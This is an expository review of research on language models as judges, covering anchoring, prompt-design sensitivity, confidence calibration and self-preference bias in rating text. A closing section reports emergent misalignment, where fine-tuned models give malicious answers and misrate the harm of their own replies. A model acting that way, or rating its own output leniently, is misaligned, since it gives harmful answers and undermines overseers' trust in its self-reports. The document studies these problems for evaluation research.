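A number in the prompt can change a rating even if it isn't part of an example. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. In some prompts, the researchers described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier version. They had drawn this score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

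The average rating still fell, clearly for seven of the eight models. It fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the fall may come from the word "revision" rather than the old score. In a closer look at two of the models, the exact score made little further difference, so any failing score may have much the same effect. In a test with one model, neither telling it to disregard the old score nor having it reason step by step reduced the fall.

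In a separate test on a company's data, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed models a wrong label for an item, and the models changed 10.18% of the judgements they had otherwise got right. This result matters more when a model rates a text, revises it and rates it again than it does for a few-shot prompt, where the scores belong to other texts. If the first score is still in the prompt, the second is not an independent judgement.

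### Fixing errors and breaking correct answers

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) measures how far a fuller prompt can correct a model's errors about offensive text. Nine models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, labelled samples of 1,000 texts from five collections: two of tweets and one each of video-game chat, comments on Fox News stories and forum comments. Each collection had its own definition of toxic, offensive or hateful text. The models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

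The zero-shot prompt named only the concept, such as "toxic". Other prompts added the collection's own definition, four labelled examples, two for each label, or both the definition and the examples. The researchers also used DSPy, a program that searches for the examples that work best, and tried definitions borrowed from other collections.

| Added to the prompt | Average accuracy | Average AUC |
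|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 80.3% | 0.868 |
| The collection's definition | 82.0% | 0.864 |
| Four examples | 81.5% | 0.874 |
| Four examples and the definition | 81.6% | 0.874 |
| Examples chosen by DSPy | 80.2% | 0.865 |
| Examples chosen by DSPy and the definition | 81.5% | 0.872 |
| A definition from elsewhere | 80.0% | 0.849 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen offensive text above a randomly chosen inoffensive one, so it doesn't depend on the model's cutoff between the two labels. The correct definition raised accuracy by 1.7 points but barely changed AUC. It seems to have shifted the cutoff without making the models better at ranking texts by offensiveness.

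The effects varied by model, which the averages don't show. Adding four examples raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.1% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 76.7% to 75.3%. Examples chosen by DSPy lowered Llama's accuracy further, to 72.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, the most accurate model without help, did slightly worse when given the definition.

Accuracy changes little partly because a new prompt can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gets 200 wrong. With examples in the prompt, it corrects 70 of those errors but gets 55 of the 800 previously correct labels wrong. The examples change 125 labels, but the number of correct labels rises only from 800 to 815, or 1.5 percentage points.

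Adding the correct definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Because there were only two possible labels, each change either corrected an error or made a correct label wrong. The definition must therefore have corrected about 6.5% of all labels, which is a third of the original errors, and made about 4.8% wrong, which is about 6% of the labels that were originally correct.

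Across all the added instructions and examples, the models corrected 34.8% of their zero-shot errors. This figure includes prompts with a definition from another collection, but the result is nearly the same with the correct definition. The share ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B, and larger models were not consistently easier to correct. A high share isn't good in itself, because tossing a coin for every text would fix half of the errors but also break half of the correct answers.

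Errors were hardest to fix when the model was confident. The models corrected 51.8% of errors they had made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those with a confidence above 90. They also corrected few of the errors they had made with very low confidence. Many of these errors were on single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", which a definition can't clarify without the rest of the conversation.

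Casanova and colleagues also tried to correct six of the models step by step. They sampled up to 100 errors per model and collection, then gave the model examples, then the definition, and finally asked it to reconsider. The models had corrected 7.5% of the errors after the examples, 16.3% after the definition and 18.7% after being asked to reconsider. Among errors with a confidence above 90, they corrected only 8.5%. This is much lower than the 34.8% for fresh prompts. One possible reason is that the models could see their earlier answers, which may have influenced them much as the old scores did in the anchoring test.

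The researchers' explanation is that a model learns its own concept of toxicity in training, and a prompt can only partly change it. To test this, they asked each model to describe the concept in its own words and measured how close the description came to each collection's definition. Models with closer descriptions tended to label that collection more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after the researchers adjusted for differences in difficulty between collections, but with only 54 model-collection pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.62. Models that were better at reproducing the texts from memory did not tend to label them more accurately.

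Examples helped far more on two tasks unrelated to toxicity, recognising irony and subjective statements. Average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.8% with examples and to 68.5% with a definition. Accuracy started much lower on these tasks, which left more room for improvement, and the models' built-in definitions of irony and subjectivity may have been less fixed. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be easier to correct.

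### The wrong definition, applied with confidence

Two of the borrowed definitions were narrow, counting a text as hate speech only if it attacked someone's identity, such as their race or religion. With these in the prompt, the models flagged too few texts in the other collections, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Two broad definitions covered any rude or disrespectful remark, or sarcasm and veiled insults between players, and led the models to flag too many texts, by 9 to 13 points.

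For the Fox News comments, which people had labelled for hate speech, average accuracy was 78.4% with a definition of hate speech written for tweets and 61.6% with the broad definition from gaming. A borrowed definition therefore does little harm to accuracy if its threshold for hate speech is about the same as the labellers'.

The results don't show that a definition borrowed from another collection can work better than the correct one. Average accuracy was 82.6% with the Fox News definition, compared with 82.0% when each collection had its own. But the first average leaves out the Fox News comments, for which that definition was the correct one, and these were among the hardest texts to label.

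The models' average confidence was 87.0 without a definition and between 85.0 and 90.6 with a borrowed one. It was highest with the narrow Fox News definition. Researchers therefore can't rely on low confidence to reveal a wrong definition. The model classifies each text by the definition in the prompt, and high confidence in that classification can be justified even if the researcher needed a different definition.

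### Examples that helped, hurt or steadied the answers

Adding examples to the prompt can raise scores on one task and lower them on a closely related one. In *Offensiveness, Hate, Emotion and GPT* (Bauer, Preisig and Volk, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled tweets as offensive or not, as hateful or not, and by emotion. The few-shot prompts contained 12 randomly chosen examples, split equally among the labels. The table shows the F1 for each task, averaged over its labels, in percent.

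| Task | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, 12 examples | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 72.6 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| Hateful or not | 42.6 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| Emotion | 74.7 | 75.7 | 67.2 | 80.5 |

The examples probably helped GPT-3.5 so much on hateful tweets because they conveyed the collection's definition of hate. The collection counted only hatred of women and immigrants, a restriction that the zero-shot prompt did not mention. Of the tweets that GPT-3.5 called hateful, 45% had that label in the collection when the prompt gave no examples, and over 60% did when it gave some. GPT-4 had scored fairly well without this information in the prompt, and Bauer, Preisig and Volk suspect that its training data included the test.

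Both models got worse at identifying offensiveness with examples in the prompt. The researchers think the random examples were confusing. The balance of labels may also have contributed. Half of the examples were offensive, compared with only 28% of the test tweets, which could have led the models to flag too many tweets. Testing this would require another set of examples with a different balance.

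Examples may also make answers more repeatable without making them more accurate. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models label 1,615 claims from messages on a white supremacist forum. The models had to decide whether each claim was worth fact-checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual, rather than rate its offensiveness. Each model labelled every claim three times, first without examples and then with one example per label.

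With examples in the prompt, most models repeated their own answers more often, but nine of the 12 agreed less with the human annotator on claims from hateful messages. The largest model, Command R+ 104B, gave the same label in all three runs for 88.8% of these claims without examples and 97.2% with them, while its agreement with the annotator fell from 54.5% to 32.1%. It became more consistent largely by labelling almost every claim "not factual", so it still matched the annotator on every claim that was not factual, but on only 10% of those worth checking, down from 55%.

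In the counterspeech study, Alali and colleagues found no significant difference between zero-shot and few-shot prompts when models scored replies one at a time. The average kappa with experts was 0.022 without examples and 0.018 with them. When the models compared two replies to the same hateful message, examples significantly lowered kappa, from 0.073 to 0.054.

Some individual models lost much more. The rank correlation between Mixtral 8×22B's scores for aggressiveness and the experts' scores fell from 0.43 to 0.16, possibly because other models had written the replies in the examples, while people had written the replies to be rated. Agreement with experts was so low throughout this study that neither kind of prompt produced a usable judge.

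### The same tweets under 12 designs

Choices that seem practical can also change the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled 3,000 tweets as offensive or not and as hateful or not. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, but three things varied: whether a prompt contained one tweet or six, whether it asked for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each label, and whether the model gave the two labels in separate prompts, together with "offensive" first, or together with "hateful" first. Each model labelled every tweet three times at temperature 1 under each of the 12 resulting designs, which produced about 756,000 labels for offensiveness and as many for hate.

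The next table gives average kappas for each model and medians for all seven. The first column compares three runs at once, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| | Same design, repeated | Different designs | Human majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
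| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Every model agreed most with itself when the design was repeated, less when the design changed, and least with people. Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 across designs, because the researchers compared designs using each model's most frequent label from three runs. Llama 4 was the most consistent when a design was repeated, but only GPT-5.4's self-agreement exceeded 0.80 across designs. GPT-5.4 also agreed most with people, though its kappa of 0.59 was modest.

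Putting six tweets in a prompt cuts the cost by about three quarters, but it also lowered the share of tweets that the models called offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. This may be because a mild insult seems harmless next to a vicious one, as Hada and colleagues observed of human annotators. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell by 20 points, while GPT-5.4's barely changed. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop is 3.5 points.

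Batching increased the share of tweets labeled hateful in three models and decreased it in four. For GPT-5.4, the share rose by 3.6 percentage points. The examples in the prompts may be partly responsible. In the prompts that Reiter and colleagues print, the one for single tweets illustrates the answer format with a tweet that is offensive but not hateful, and the one for six tweets adds a second example that is both offensive and hateful. If the prompts differ this way in all the designs, the comparison tests a change of examples as well as a change of format.

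Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels. The share of offensive labels rose by 2.3 points on average, and the share of hateful labels fell by 1.0. The fall comes from a 12-point drop in Llama 3.1 8B. The other six models called more tweets hateful, by 0.9 points on average.

The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. GPT-5.4 called an average of 18.6% of the tweets hateful across the designs, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4o mini. For the same set of tweets, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all 84 combinations of model and design.

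Ordinary margins of error don't include the variation between runs, designs and models. For the share of offensive tweets, the usual calculation for a sample of 3,000 gives about ±1.5 points. Adding the variation between repeated runs raises the margin to ±1.6, then adding designs raises it to ±11.1 and adding models to ±12.8. For hateful tweets, the final margin is ±17.7. These margins apply to someone who picks a model and a design at random from those in the study, including the erratic Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who has checked one combination against human labels has less reason to worry about the others.

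### Are people as sensitive to the design?

People's labels also depend on how researchers ask for them. An earlier project collected 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, using five versions of the task. Across versions, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share of offensive labels and 2.7 for the share of hateful labels. None of the versions asked for confidence, so the fairest comparison is with the six model designs that also left it out. Their standard deviations were 4.6 points for offensive labels (1.4 times the human figure) and 5.1 for hateful labels (1.9 times). The models were therefore more sensitive to the task design than people were, though the human versions and the model designs did not vary in the same ways.

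Giving both labels together instead of separately also had opposite effects on people and models. The share of tweets labelled offensive fell by 6.0 points for people and rose by 2.7 points for models, so a trial with human annotators can't show how a model will respond to a design.

### What stated confidence can tell

Reiter and colleagues sorted the models' labels into ten bands by confidence score and compared the average confidence in each band with how often the labels matched another source. If labels with 90% confidence match that source 70% of the time, the gap is 20 points. For offensiveness, the average gap was 5 points when the other source was the same model under another design, 16 when it was the human majority label, and 22 when it was a single human annotator. The scores were a fair guide to whether the model would repeat its label, but they overstated how often people would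 agree.

Showing the models six tweets at once lowered their average confidence about offensiveness by 6.6 points, so a rule such as "keep only labels above 90%" would keep different tweets depending on how many were shown together.

Confidence was still useful for finding unstable labels. GPT-5.4 changed its offensiveness label between designs for 14.3% of the tweets. Given one tweet whose label changed and one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4's average confidence was lower for the first about 93% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figure was 71%. A researcher using GPT-5.4 could therefore send the tweets with the lowest average confidence to human annotators, although the averages in this test came from running several designs.

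## Does a model rate its own text more leniently than other text?

The test by Das and colleagues could not show whether ChatGPT was lenient toward its own sentences, because it included no similar sentences by another writer. A model that misses many of its own offensive texts may be lenient toward them, but it may also miss just as many by others, or its insults may be subtler than most, so that any judge would miss them.

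To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the same judge to rate texts from several source models (the models that wrote the texts), and they need human labels for all the texts. Without labels for the other models' texts, they can't tell how many offensive ones the judge missed there. It also helps to have the other source models rate the texts. The table gives the share of offensive texts that two judges flag in two invented cases.

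| | Flagged by judge A | Flagged by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes subtler insults** | | |
| Offensive texts by A | 70% | 70% |
| Offensive texts by B | 90% | 90% |
| **Each judge favours its own text** | | |
| Offensive texts by A | 70% | 90% |
| Offensive texts by B | 90% | 70% |

Judge A's results are the same in both cases, so a researcher who tested only judge A could not tell subtle insults from favouritism.

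Texts from different sources differ in difficulty. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, used a test set in which GPT-3 had written 40% of the texts. Accuracy was 20% higher on GPT-3's texts than on those by people. GPT-3's toxic texts may have been easier to recognise, so this doesn't imply that the detectors favoured GPT-3.

*RADAR* (2025), which proposes a method for evaluating safety with several models, describes leniency as a raised threshold: a judge needs stronger signs of harm before it flags text from its own model family, so it misses more of the harmful text. This would lower the judge's sensitivity on its own family's text and raise its specificity.

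### When a model is right to prefer its own text

Most research on this question concerns the quality of answers, not offensiveness. In these studies, a model compares its own answer with another model's and picks the better one. If its own answers are better, it should pick them most of the time. Self-preference means favouring one's own text more than its quality justifies, so measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality.

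Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, get this estimate from three models of other families: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The combined verdict of the three is the gold judgement, and the measure of bias is a subtraction:

self-preference = share of comparisons that the judge awards to its own answers − share that the gold judgements award to them

Qwen 2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. It preferred its own in 52.3% of cases, while the gold judgements preferred them in 54.5%. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of cases, so comparing the two models' ratings without the gold judgements would have wrongly suggested that Qwen overrated its own answers.

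The gold judgements are an imperfect substitute for human ones. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, they agreed with people about the better answer in 74% of cases. The overall results were much closer because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The larger model took 66% of the wins according to the gold judgements and 63% according to people. The errors would not cancel out if the gold models shared a judge's biases.

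By this measure, small models favored their own output far more than large ones did. The smallest version of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 41.7 percentage points, and the version with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as judges.

Some of the preference was for a writing style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

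Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the reference. Nine models answered 596 requests, which produced 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the nine models rated the same answers. The researchers then estimated self-preference with a regression. In simplified form it is

judge's score = β × human score + γ

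where γ counts only if the judge wrote the answer. The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows people, and γ is the self-preference. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.50 gets 0.40 from the judge when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge did. The full regression also allows for each judge's general strictness, and for a tendency to favour models of the same family.

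The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models of their own family. These effects were small, but the models' scores were also close together, with most averages between 0.90 and 1.00. For instance, a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about the size of the self-preference, so self-preference could decide which of them ranks higher.

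Faulty human ratings can inflate these estimates. If annotators overlook a real merit in a model's answers but the judge's scores reflect it, the regression treats the difference as self-preference. However, the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with those of models from other families. They excluded potentially harmful requests, so the study can't show whether the same judges would rate their own offensive text more leniently.

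Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model, once in each order, and the choice counted only if it was the same both times. For comparison, the researchers measured how often the model consistently chose a given answer when neither of the two was its own.

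| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose a given answer by another model in both orders | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no preference either way. This does not necessarily mean that those three were impartial. Llama 3.2 3B almost always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, so its choice hardly depended on what the answers said.

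The subtraction used by Yang and colleagues doesn't seem to remove a judge's general preference for a style, though they argue that it does. A judge that prefers long answers, writes long answers and never recognises its own work might choose its own answer 80% of the time. When both answers are by others, it would choose a given one about half the time, because either may be the longer. The measured self-preference would be 30 points. The judge does favour its own text, but only because of its length, and it would favour any other model that wrote at the same length.

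The quality scores may also contain some errors. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic division into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of cases. The researchers chose these answers because they were hard to separate, so agreement may be higher for the rest.

### An equally poor answer by another model

A judge can also choose its own bad answer because it can't recognise the better one. A model that gets a maths problem wrong often can't tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong solution about half the time, and a comparison with gold judgements will count those choices as self-preference.

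In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for the difficulty of the question. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competing answer, and measured the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same competitor, and measured the probability again. The question was equally hard, but the judge could no longer favour itself. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second.

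They applied the control to four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The surplus was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments, and about half no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The table shows some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Surplus, in points |
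|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, general requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-3.5, news summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |

The smallest Qwen model chose between answers as if at random, regardless of who had written the worse one. This probably explains its high self-preference score in the 2025 study. If its own answers should have won 8% of comparisons and it picked them in 50%, subtracting the first figure from the second would give 42 points of self-preference, even if the model did not favour its own text.

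The control also reverses the conclusion about model size. On the general requests, the surplus was zero for Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own text.

GPT-3.5 is of particular interest because it is the model that rated its own descriptions of nationalities. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. But the gold judgements for these summaries came from GPT-5, a model of the same family. If GPT-5 was lenient toward GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it would have labelled only their plainly bad summaries as inferior, and the two judges could have rejected these more often because they were worse than the inferior summaries by other models. Roytburg and colleagues ask for human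 gold labels in future work.

Another weakness of their matching is that two answers that lost to the same competitor may not be equally bad. The match seems reasonable on average, because judges that beat the competing answers more often had substitutes that also beat them more often (a correlation of 0.85).

The control removed less of the bias on most tasks without a single correct answer. It removed 98.8% for maths problems, but 79.2% for general requests and 67.6% for a test of truthful answers. Multiple-choice knowledge questions were an exception, with a clear surplus for most of the judges. Offensiveness has no answer key, so the maths result is a poor guide to how much bias would remain in offensiveness ratings. An equivalent control would use texts that people had rated as equally offensive, some written by the judge and some by other models, and compare how many of each the judge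 failed to flag.

### Leniency about harm

There is less evidence on safety judgements, and much of it compares judges with each other instead of with people.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had models grade answers on HealthBench, a test of health-related conversations in which judges check each answer against a list of criteria. Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models, and one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Whether a remark is demeaning is harder to verify than whether an answer follows instructions.

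*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a difference that looks like a model being lenient toward another model in its family. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both judged whether replies were safe, using a subset of 150. Both rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies safe, but for Gemini 3 Pro's replies the Gemini judge's figure was 26% and GPT-4o's was 18%. Because the judges agreed about Claude, the gap can't be explained by the Gemini judge being more lenient in general.

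The gap is small, however. The percentages are consistent with 50 replies per model, in which case the Gemini judge passed 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's replies and GPT-4o passed 9. Two human experts checked 270 replies from the full study and agreed with the Gemini judge on 86.7% of them, but without a separate figure for each source model, we can't tell which judge was right about those four replies.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests that could put children at risk. Three of the seven, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the responses, so each graded its own as well as the others'. Any leniency by Claude Opus 4.6 would matter most, because its grades carried 70% of the weight in the combined score. Claude Fable 5, another Claude model, had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%.

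Modest leniency could hardly explain the gap between that figure and GPT-5.4's 58.0%, but it could change the order of models with similar scores. The combined grades agreed with parents' labels slightly more than parents agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.55 versus 0.52). But the 0.55 covers responses from several models together, so the grades could still be lenient toward one of them.

### Hate speech from nine models

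*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test described at the start, because it compares one judge with human labels for each of nine source models. The judge, GPT-5-mini, labelled texts about groups of people as hateful, not hateful or, if the source model had declined to answer, not applicable. People labelled 100 texts from each model, and GPT-5-mini gave the same label for 788 of the 900 (87.6%).

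That percentage may be slightly too high. GPT-5-mini gave no valid label for 124 texts, so a person labelled them instead. If all of these texts were in the sample and counted as agreements, GPT-5-mini's own labels matched the human labels on 664 of the other 776 texts, or 85.6%.

ChatGPT labelled 59 texts hateful that people had not, and it missed 19 that people had. Its sensitivity was 0.92. Its specificity, calculated from the published figures with refusals counted as not hateful, was about 0.91. The other 34 disagreements were only about whether a text was a refusal.

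The disagreement rate varied widely by source. The middle column of the next table gives GPT-5-mini's own count of hateful texts in the full collection.

| Source model | Hateful texts among 1,836, according to the judge | Judge and people disagreed, in 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 742 | 36% |
| Dolly 2 (Databricks) | 857 | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0% |
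| GPT-OSS | 0 | 0% |

These results don't show whether GPT-5-mini is more lenient towards text by other OpenAI models. It disagreed with people on 36% of the texts by a Meta model, mostly by calling harmless texts hateful, and on none of the texts by GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two recent OpenAI models. But a lenient judge is one that misses hateful text, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced none. GPT-5-mini's sensitivity on their texts, meaning the share of hateful texts it detects, is therefore undefined. Its perfect agreement with people on these texts is compatible both with complete fairness and with rating anything by an OpenAI model as harmless.

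The sample gives little information even about false alarms. Both models declined to answer about 83% of the time, so a sample of 100 would contain only about 17 real answers. A judge that wrongly flags 16% of harmless texts would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right.

The zeros in the middle column also come from GPT-5-mini's ratings, and it would have produced the same zeros if it had overlooked hate speech from related models. The human labels are an independent check, and people found no hateful text in either sample of 100. But a model that wrote hateful text 3% of the time would still produce none in a sample of 100 about one time in 20.

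The 17% disagreement over GPT-4's responses also isn't evidence that GPT-5-mini rates a related model more harshly. In all 17 cases, people labelled the response a refusal and GPT-5-mini labelled it an answer that wasn't hateful.

GPT-3.5's texts provide a better test. About a quarter of them were hateful, so the sample probably contained about 25 hateful texts. GPT-5-mini, the judge, disagreed with people on only one text in the sample, hateful or not. It clearly wasn't lenient toward GPT-3.5, which makes general leniency toward OpenAI's models less likely, though GPT-3.5's hate speech may have been easy to recognise.

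OPT's texts, by contrast, may have been hard to judge. Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense and some texts contained swearing without being hateful. Either could make a judge wrongly flag a text, whoever wrote it.

GPT-5-mini also rated an older collection of 7,838 texts that already had human labels, and it matched those labels on 86.4% of them. It disagreed with the labels on 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5 and 16.7% of those from GPT-4, compared with 7.0% for Vicuna, 16.5% for Dolly and 28.9% for OPT. The rates for the two OpenAI models were far apart, and each was close to the rate for a model from another developer, which doesn't fit a uniform preference for text from OpenAI models.

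This collection is more informative because GPT-4 wrote 312 of the hateful texts in it. But the published rates combine missed hate speech with false alarms. Over the whole collection, GPT-5-mini failed to flag 299 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 748 harmless ones. A breakdown by source model would show whether the 299 came disproportionately from GPT-4, which would suggest leniency. GPT-5-mini wrote none of the texts in either collection, so the study concerns leniency toward related models rather than strict self-rating.

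### Two judges on mental-health replies

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) checked, without human labels, whether judges favour models from their own family. Eight models played counsellors in simulated conversations, and GPT-4o mini judged whether their replies were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the replies again. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of the replies by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had expected favouritism to raise agreement on the replies by OpenAI's model. Because agreement was slightly lower on those replies, they concluded that the judges did not favour their own families.

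Their expectation is questionable. If GPT-4o mini rated GPT-3.5's text leniently and the Gemini judge did not, the two judges would agree less about that text, not more. If the Gemini judge also rated Gemini's text leniently, they would agree less there too, and the two agreement percentages could be nearly equal. The result therefore doesn't rule out that both judges favoured their own family to a similar degree.

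The direction of the disagreements would be more revealing. The judges would disagree on about 40 out of 100 replies by GPT-3.5. If GPT-4o mini was the milder judge in 20 of those, there would be no sign of favouritism. Being milder in 35 would be a sign of it, unless GPT-4o mini was equally mild about other models' replies.

The judges also agreed too little for a fine comparison. On the replies by the other six models, agreement ranged from 40.6% to 57.1%, and for five of the six it was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so at least one judge must have made many errors. In a separate check on 100 dialogues, GPT-4o mini matched one expert on 86.8% of the usable cases and another on 80.0%, but the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39, and the check did not separate the replies by source model.

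### Text presented as the model's own

These studies all test whether a judge favours text that it or a related model wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models also judge an action to be safer when the conversation presents it as their own. The nationality experiment could not have detected such an effect, because its prompt gave ChatGPT no sign that it had written the texts.

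## Can a model that has learned harmful behaviour rate itself accurately?

A self-rating matters most when a model's behaviour has gone wrong, for instance after a company has trained the model further on company data. But the training that changed the behaviour may also have changed the model's judgement. A model that has started to write insults might also rate them as harmless, so its self-ratings would stay the same while its text got worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns against asking a model whether it has changed, because the answer comes from the same parameters that may have changed.

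### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can test this by deliberately making a model misbehave through fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model is misaligned if it doesn't behave as its developers intend, and this effect is called emergent misalignment because the misalignment appears far outside the subject of the training.

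*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave a list that began with robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

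The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a character the model had already learned to imitate. If so, that character might also affect how the model rates text and describes itself.

### Harm ratings by six fine-tuned models

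In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one kind of bad data: insecure code, or harmful advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. Each version answered 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous activities and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). This scale covers more than offensiveness, since dangerous medical advice scores high even if it is polite.

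Each version then estimated the score an independent evaluator would give its reply, once before writing the reply and once with the reply in the prompt. In both cases, the estimates were too high for harmless replies and too low for harmful ones. Seeing the reply made them only slightly more accurate. The fine-tuned versions made the same kinds of error when they rated each other's replies. When GPT-4o mini had given a reply a 1, the version trained on financial advice typically rated it about two points too high.

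"Too high" and "too low" here mean higher and lower than GPT-4o mini's score, because no people rated the replies. The training may therefore not have damaged the models' judgement as much as the pattern suggests. Errors by GPT-4o mini would produce part of the pattern even if the other rater were perfect. Suppose GPT-4o mini gives 100 replies a 5, but 20 of them deserve a 3. A perfect rater would give these 100 replies an average of 4.6 and would seem too lenient by 0.4 points. A rater that answers 3 to almost everything would also produce the pattern, whether or not it was biased in favour of harmful replies.

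Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such regression to the mean. They also suggest that a malicious character might regard harmful advice as normal and harmless replies as odd. However, all six versions made the same kinds of error, including three that consistently described themselves as aligned. It would help to have the original Qwen rate the same replies, because equally large errors would mean that the fine-tuning was not the cause.

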